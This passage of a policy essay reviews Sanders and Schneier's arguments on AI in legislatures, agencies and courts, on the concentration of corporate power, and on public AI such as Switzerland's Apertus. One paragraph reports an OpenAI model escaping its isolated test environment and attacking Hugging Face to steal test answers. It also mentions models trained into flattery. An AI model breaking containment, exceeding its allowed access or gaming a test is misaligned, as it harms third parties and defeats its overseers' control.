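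AI may have more effect on how detailed laws are. If legislators use it to write thousands of special cases into a law instead of leaving them to an agency, they also create many more places to hide a favour. Sanders and Schneier use the political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for loopholes that readers may not notice until the law takes effect.

Another reader found this contradictory, because the extra text would be redundant if AI applied a general principle correctly to every case and wrong if it applied the principle badly. But many cases don't follow from a principle. Somebody has to choose an income limit or an exemption for small farms, and legislators don't have time to make a thousand such choices. The bigger problem is that they don't have time to agree on them either, so in practice whoever instructed the AI would make many of them. Opponents could use AI to look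 for loopholes, as a third reader suggested, but only if they get the final text well before the vote.

Others hope that AI will make the law shorter. Federal law runs to about 260 million lines, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025), which compares the opportunity to shorten it to the emperor Justinian's reduction of Roman law. Ohio has used AI to revise its administrative code since 2020, and Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor, says this removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. That figure is Husted's own and doesn't measure the effects of the cuts. Husted, now a US senator, wants to do the same with federal law as a form of deregulation. Cutting that much law is also policymaking, because someone must decide which rules are unnecessary.

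In December 2026 a California lawmaker proposed banning any use of AI in writing state laws, according to Delaware Public Media's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026). A ban would be hard to enforce because a legislative aide could use a chatbot on a phone. Disclosure, which Sanders and Schneier wanted from Rosário, also depends on honesty, but more people may comply because it is less demanding.

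### Federal agencies

Agencies can adopt AI with less debate than a legislature can, because no vote is required. In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led unofficially, reportedly ran sensitive government data through AI programs to find spending to cut. In February, Sanders and Schneier warned that software might replace civil servants. In September, according to Schneier on Security, they concluded that Musk's vision had more to do with consolidating power than with benefiting the public, but that a different administration could put the same technology to good use. Sanders did not co-write Schneier's separate criticism of DOGE's data security.

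Civil servants carrying out a president's orders can ask for the legal basis or report an abuse, but software doing the same job won't do either unless someone designs it to. In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders did not expect AI to replace these workers "anytime soon", according to a review on Schneier on Security. DOGE suggests that whether AI replaces them depends on what a government wants as well as on what AI can do.

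In April 2026 the White House budget office listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across the federal government. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, note that this is 70% more than in the last list under President Biden, which implies about 2,100 then. They pick out some alarming entries:

- The health department hired the data company Palantir to scan grant applications for conflicts with the administration's policies.
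- The Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict which new inmates will misbehave.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs is developing one to assess suicide risk from calls to its crisis line.
- The Department of Energy is testing AI control of nuclear reactors.

They then argue that any of these could be done responsibly. Prisons have used statistics to classify inmates for decades, and automatic control is well established in nuclear plants. On the grants, they say that critics mostly object to the policy itself, and that agencies are supposed to follow executive orders. They seem to dismiss the objection too quickly, given their argument elsewhere that AI amplifies power. Software changes the policy's effect because it can apply a political test to every application, while officials reading by hand can enforce one only inconsistently.

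The essay also relies heavily on a simple count. Sanders and Schneier say that the list represents a transfer of decisions to machines "on a massive scale", but they also complain that most entries are about a sentence long. A count doesn't show whether an entry is a small trial or a system that affects millions of people, and this one includes uses that agencies have only planned. Their main example of a good use is translation, which helps a border officer talk to someone when they don't share a language. Translation entries rose from 58 to 70, about 21%, much more slowly than the list as a whole.

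Sanders and Schneier draw their conditions for acceptable use mainly from France and Canada. A French law of 2016 requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm has helped decide their case, to let them appeal to a human, and to open the algorithm to public records requests. Canada requires agencies to score the risks of automated decisions about citizens, explain the benefits and consult certain stakeholders from the start. They would also require agencies to take public comments and give substantive replies before beginning any sensitive use. Only one of their alarming examples, the prison system, involves any plan to consult the public. The others are exempt from the consultation requirement because their agencies did not classify them as "high impact", a label that agencies apply inconsistently. An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason not to apply the label, so it probably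 needs an outside check.

### Courts and the flood of text

Four months earlier, Sanders and Schneier had argued in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that many institutions relied on the effort of writing to keep volume down, a weakness that public comment periods share. Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, closed to submissions in 2023 because it was getting so many AI-written stories. Legislators now get floods of AI-written comments, as courts do of filings, especially from people without lawyers. The institutions use AI to sort the material and senders use better AI to get past it, which the essay calls an arms race.

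AI triage may not be enough for courts to keep up with a rise in filings. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings a month and each takes three hours. If easier drafting triples the number of filings and AI halves the time each one takes, the court's monthly workload still rises from 3,000 hours to 4,500.

Because lawsuits are expensive, filing one also shows the other side that the plaintiff is serious. In their book, Schneier and Sanders predict that a threatening legal letter will mean less once a chatbot can write it. More than 90% of cases in countries with English-derived legal systems end in a settlement, and they also consider that more disputes might settle early or never reach court if AI helps lawyers predict verdicts. In their 2026 essay, they suggest that an increase in filings came first. Some of this increase is good, though, because it includes people with valid claims who could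 never afford a lawyer.

In June 2024 Brazil's solicitor general, who represents the federal government in court, announced that the office would use AI to triage thousands of lawsuits. Brazil pays more than 1% of its GDP each year in court-ordered debts, so even a slightly better defence could save a great deal of money. But the office represents one side in these cases, and the people on the other side may be owed the money. The tool could help the office pay valid claims sooner or fight them harder, and savings alone wouldn't show which had happened.

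Schneier and Sanders want more spending on public defenders, so that AI doesn't become an excuse for giving each one more clients. Miami-Dade County gave its public defenders AI tools in 2023, but Schneier and Sanders did not know how that had turned out. They also suggest that courts charge higher fees as the same party files more suits. This is one of their better ideas, because it makes bulk filing more expensive without raising the fee for a first lawsuit, and the court doesn't have to work out whether AI wrote anything. A determined company could still avoid the higher fees by splitting its suits among subsidiaries.

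Detecting AI text looks much less promising. Sanders and Schneier doubt that any editor or program can keep telling human and machine writing apart, and Fortune (2025) likewise expects detectors never to gain a lasting advantage. Watermarks, hidden signals that a developer adds to a model's text, work only if the developer cooperates. Sanders and Schneier don't object to a citizen getting help with a letter, since rich people have always paid for such help, but they do object to a lobbyist sending hundreds of letters under other people's names. A legislature could address that by checking that senders exist and agree with the letters sent in their names, although identity checks would discourage some honest people from writing.

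### Adapting or starting again

Sanders and Schneier think existing institutions can survive AI's effects if they change. They propose to regulate AI, resist harmful uses, adopt helpful ones and "renovate" democratic institutions. This renovation can be extensive, but it keeps legislatures, courts and agencies in place.

Their example of an institution that adapted is the magazine Clarkesworld, which reopened and says it can tell human stories from machine-made ones. They admit that nobody knows how long this will last. If it stops working, a magazine can accept stories only from writers it trusts. Public institutions have fewer ways to adapt because they have to stay open to strangers. A court can't hear only from plaintiffs it knows, and a legislator shouldn't listen only to familiar constituents.

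They also depend more on trust. A reader of the arms race essay complained that it proposes using AI to fix problems created with AI. A citizen who suspects that software will read and answer a letter has little reason to send it, even if the software is accurate. Eubanks similarly accuses the book of distorting political problems "to fit a single solution". That is only partly fair, because some of the authors' best remedies, such as rising court fees and appeals to a human, need no AI.

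Allison Stanger calls for a deeper redesign in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Stanger argues that a few private firms are already writing the rules people live under, and that civil society should build an alternative. Local bodies would run it, users could leave with their data, every answer would show its sources, and people could reverse errors. Stanger says such practices already operate at state scale in Taiwan. But the decline of Taiwan's consultation site suggests that new institutions can also lose the public's attention.

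The Center for Racial Justice's *Report finds most support V.I. Constitutional Convention, despite low public awareness* (2026) describes a survey of 696 Virgin Islands residents. In the survey, 65% thought it important for the territory to ratify its own constitution, but 63% knew little or nothing about the convention that was writing it.

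## Concentration of power and the case for public AI

Campaigns, legislatures and public agencies mostly get their AI from a few companies. Sanders and Schneier (2026) say in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that the most urgent risk AI poses is the concentration of power, wealth and control among the owners of such companies.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that AI companies want the income of whole industries. They write that AI has arguably already taken over customer service and consumer sales, and that software development, design, management and legal work come next. US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres in 2026, which is small compared with the income they hope to capture. If the companies succeed, money that now goes to many workers and smaller businesses will go to a few owners.

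But a company that wants an industry's income may not get it. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes AI models as increasingly interchangeable, since users prefer the top model to the second, third or even tenth best only about six times in ten. Companies that sell near-identical products usually have to compete on price, which leaves more of the value with their customers.

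The next premise, that wealth buys political influence, has better support, partly because it doesn't depend on future profits. A company can spend what its investors have already given it. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. Political groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic also spent millions on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary, in a fight over AI safety rules. Schneier and Sanders dismiss both sides' talk of safety as mostly marketing, because both companies profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful. They may be right about the companies, but the danger could still be real.

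The last premise is that private control leaves public decisions to companies. Anthropic had refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI took its place within hours. Sanders and Schneier admire the refusal but call it primarily posturing. They argue that if the public finds these uses unacceptable, the law should forbid them, because the government can get around one company's refusal by switching to another supplier.

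Together, the premises describe a loop in which companies use their influence to block laws that would reduce that influence. This is the best reason for putting concentration of power first, since concentrated power makes AI's other harms harder to fix.

### The social media comparison

*Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, published in Schneier on Security in 2024, described an earlier version of this loop. It traces the harm done by social media to five features: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. Advertising came first, because users would not pay for websites. Targeted advertising then rewarded companies for collecting personal data and for promoting whatever kept people on the site, often whatever made them angry. Users who left would lose their friends and saved posts, so a few firms could treat them badly and still keep them.

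AI could repeat each step. A reader can scroll past an advertisement on a search page, but can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because the toaster is good or because its manufacturer paid. An assistant that manages someone's day needs to know far more about that person than a search engine does, and it becomes harder to give up as it learns.

The forecast about advertising has held up. By January 2026, Sanders and Schneier were writing about AI companies preparing to sell ads, according to Schneier on Security. The comparison with social media is weaker on lock-in. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, whereas a chatbot user can switch independently and loses only a personal history. A rule that let users take this history to a competitor would remove much of the problem. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier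 (2025) call for such a rule and a federal privacy law.

### Technology problems and "capitalism problems"

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, a joint essay (Schneier on Security, August 2026), divides complaints about AI into technological problems and questions about incentives under capitalism. The technological problems include models mixing up facts and falling for simple tricks. The questions about incentives include who gets the benefits, who pays for the electricity and whether publishers lose their income.

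One example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient and explain things more fully, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases. Market incentives determine which one happens, so a better model would not help the four doctors.

The division works less well when a model would misbehave no matter who owned it. In July 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment. The model broke out and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. Schneier has written about this case, both alone and with Barath Raghavan, but not with Sanders. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters for the test, and a more cautious lab might have built a stronger barrier. Still, a public laboratory that trained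 a model in the same way could get the same behaviour, because the model was pursuing its assigned task.

The essay also blames companies for flattery, saying they choose to train models that please their users. But developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like flattery, so a public developer using that method would have to correct for it too. There is already some evidence that public ownership does not prevent such faults. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that the publicly built Swiss model Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems.

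None of this makes the distinction wrong, since the two authors do count some faults as technological. But it becomes a problem when they use it against proposals to pause AI research. They say these proposals ignore the social problems, that China's success with freely downloadable models makes pledges to scale back futile, and that the goal should be to steer AI rather than slow it.

Researchers who want a pause can answer that they proposed one for all the key developers, not a pledge by one company or country. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which Yoshua Bengio signed, asked for at least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the companies would not agree. It was meant to give time to develop shared safety rules, which a change of ownership doesn't supply. These researchers also point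 to competition. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* presents the Pentagon dispute as a "race to the bottom", and a rule binding every developer is one way to stop such a race.

The practical objection remains, because no such agreement exists and China would have to join it. But Schneier and Sanders are less opposed to slowing down than they sound, since in another essay the same month they proposed limiting the resources spent on training according to the cost and benefit to the public.

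### What public AI is

Public AI means models that public institutions develop and run under democratic control. Several other arrangements sound similar:

| Arrangement | Who owns or pays | Who controls the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI | Public institutions | Public institutions, under democratic control |
| AI public option | Public institutions, while companies keep selling their own products | The same institutions, for the public model only |
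| Sovereign AI | A country hosts or pays for the infrastructure | Possibly a private or foreign company |
| Government shareholding | The state and private investors | The company, with government votes and board seats |
| Nationalisation | The state, after taking over an existing company | Government agencies |

The difference between public and sovereign AI matters most in Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), which Sanders co-wrote. Canada is spending $2 billion over five years on its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, and OpenAI has lobbied for business there through its OpenAI for Countries programme. Even with a data centre on Canadian soil, an American company would still be in charge and subject to American law. The essay calls for Canada to build a new public model rather than take over a company, despite the word "nationalized" in the title.

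It also uses a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, to argue that private control is dangerous. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations but overruled employees who wanted to alert the police. Democratic oversight could at least settle the rules for such cases in public. One reader, however, asked whether a national chatbot would secretly watch every resident. A public model would need strict limits on who can read people's conversations, or it could become a worse surveillance risk than the private one.

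The public option is meant to discipline companies through competition. If a city pays a company $10 to translate a document and a public model can do it equally well for $4, the company must cut its price or offer something worth the extra $6. Competition could also affect conduct. If the public model carries no advertising and publishes its training data, a company that runs ads or keeps its data secret has to give customers another reason to stay. This works only if the public model is good enough for the task, people know about it, and switching is easy.

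### Apertus

Switzerland has gone furthest in testing the idea. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the language model Apertus in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, using 4,096 specialised chips and hydroelectric power.

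Schneier and Sanders estimate that the computing for Apertus would cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial rates. The range comes from 6 million chip-hours for the final training run, or perhaps 10 million including experiments, at $6 to $10 an hour. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 others contributed. The project was cheap partly because Switzerland had already bought the supercomputer.

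The team removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training, including owners who opted out only after others had collected the data. Schneier and Sanders elsewhere call all the training data "licensed", which seems too strong because an owner who hasn't opted out has not necessarily given permission. The team also does not pay the writers whose work it uses to train Apertus.

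The developers also wrote an eleven-article charter of Swiss civic values. Average agreement with its principles was 97% among about 140 residents. To train the model on the charter, the developers asked it controversial questions, had a second model score its answers, and used the scores to reward or penalize it. The second model was Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so the public project relied on a corporate product even for this step.

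Apertus is public but only weakly democratic. A survey of 140 people gives the public little control over it, and Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that its scientists deliberately keep it independent of Swiss political institutions and don't want to give up authority over their project.

The first version of Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, while GPT-5 scored over 92%. The Canada essay puts Apertus "a year or two" behind the main corporate models. That is generous, because Schneier and Sanders themselves compare its scores to those of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. They also estimate, from past preference tests of other models, that users might prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's a third of the time. But those tests use short chats, which are weak evidence of how well a model handles longer jobs, such as writing and testing software.

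Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it accepts images, can reason before answering and handles four times as much text at once, and version 2 should arrive "in months, not years". In the announcement from CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is not about competing with the leading private models. The announcement also calls the project "sovereign AI", so its makers do not observe the distinction that Schneier and Sanders draw between sovereign AI and public AI.

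Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard for the model to compete. Downloads don't measure use, since one copy may serve many people or none. By comparison, the ChatGPT app has passed one billion monthly users, according to Netzwoche's *ChatGPT-App erreicht in Rekordzeit 1 Milliarde User pro Monat* (2026).

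The uses of Apertus are modest and sensible. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. The Swiss digital agency Liip uses it in the open-source version of a Zurich city chatbot, but the main version uses an OpenAI model. Apertus has given public bodies and newsrooms an alternative, but there is no sign yet that OpenAI has changed a price or a policy in response.

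### Shares in June, nationalisation in August

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the US government take 50% of the stock in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Votes and board seats would give the public some control, and a national fund would share the profits. Nathan Sanders and Schneier support both goals but think the plan would tie the government to the companies' success. If the fund gained whenever the chipmaker Nvidia grew, its managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips, whatever the consequences. They point to Norway, whose wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but hasn't made them greener. They would rather share the money through taxes and influence the technology through a public option. They say the aim is not to seize corporate AI as a public asset.

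Two months later, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over both companies if they fail financially. National laboratories would develop the models, with oversight from Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Investors and executives would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would move towards civil service levels.

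The two essays are consistent on the conflict of interest, because a half-owned company still has a share price to protect and a national laboratory does not. The August plan also applies only after a collapse, so it doesn't involve seizing a healthy business. But the utilities would still need revenue from customers, which would give the government some interest in heavier AI use. Nationalisation would also take over two of the companies that a public option is supposed to compete with.

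The plan is harder to reconcile with what they wrote eight months earlier. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) said outright that they did not trust the federal government to build or operate AI in the public interest, and preferred the states. In the August essay, they propose giving the leading models to federal agencies but do not explain what had changed. Congressional oversight and local control of the computers would help a little.

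The market premise also has problems. Schneier and Sanders argue that models lose their value within months and that competitors give away similar ones that are only a few months behind. If so, the public would be paying to rescue two laboratories whose products it could nearly match at no cost. One could reply that somebody still has to train the next model, and that the free ones come largely from China. But another reader pointed out that a private buyer might buy what remains of the laboratories.

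So far the condition has not been met. The essay cites a fall in Nvidia's shares and a plunge in SpaceX's after its stock market debut. But Schneier and Sanders note that both AI companies filed in June to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. The filings show that the companies expect to find buyers, but not that they will ever be profitable. Schneier and Sanders call the timing of any collapse unclear.

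### Objections and other remedies

A rich country can afford $100 million of computing, so cost is a weak objection to a model like Apertus. It is a strong objection to nationalising the leading laboratories, because keeping up with the companies costs far more. Singapore's public project, SEA-LION, began by training its own small models and now mostly adapts models from Google and Alibaba. Countries could reduce the cost by sharing a model, and a coming version of SEA-LION will use Apertus.

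The lag in capability follows from the low budget. According to the Canada essay, an older model is more than adequate for the vast majority of applications. That is plausible for translating documents, and Liip concluded after eight months that Apertus and another model it tested both "get the job done" in answering users' questions. But this does little to address concerns about who controls the most powerful systems, because a model that is years behind can hold down the price of routine work while the companies keep their lead in everything else.

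Political capture is the most serious objection to public AI. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the administration labelled it a supply-chain risk and threatened to use emergency production powers against it. If the government had owned the laboratory, officials could have ordered it to comply. In a 2023 essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, Schneier and Sanders conceded that the government is "by no means a perfect beacon of transparency", but judged it riskier to leave AI entirely to Silicon Valley. Their argument supports having a public model alongside private ones, but not giving one government most of the leading models.

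Publishing a model openly offers some protection, because people who distrust a new version can keep running the old one. Independence from politicians, as at Apertus, offers more, but it also weakens the democratic control that is supposed to justify public AI. Laws that fix a model's permitted uses in advance, with an independent body to run it, would be a reasonable compromise.

Some of the authors' other remedies might achieve much of this without a public model. The authors call antitrust law the government's biggest source of leverage over technology companies. They also favour taxing AI, either on data centres' electricity use or on the tokens that models process. Such a tax could pay for job training or public health services, as Sanders and Schneier suggest for the states. It would not cover models that people run on their own computers, and companies could pass some of it on to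 customers. Regulation can forbid harmful conduct but can't make a company offer an unprofitable product, which is the best argument for also having a public option.

They defend state regulation against a proposed ten-year federal ban on it, noting that carmakers and toymakers already cope with different state rules. AI Frontiers likewise reports no known clear case in which a company cannot obey two states' AI laws at once, but warns that the extra cost falls especially on smaller firms. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would add to the concentration they are meant to reduce.

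President Trump signed an order against state AI laws hours after an essay Sanders co-wrote on the ban appeared. The order directed his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them, according to Schneier on Security. The essay had proposed that states build public AI with federal money, which they would have to request from the same administration.
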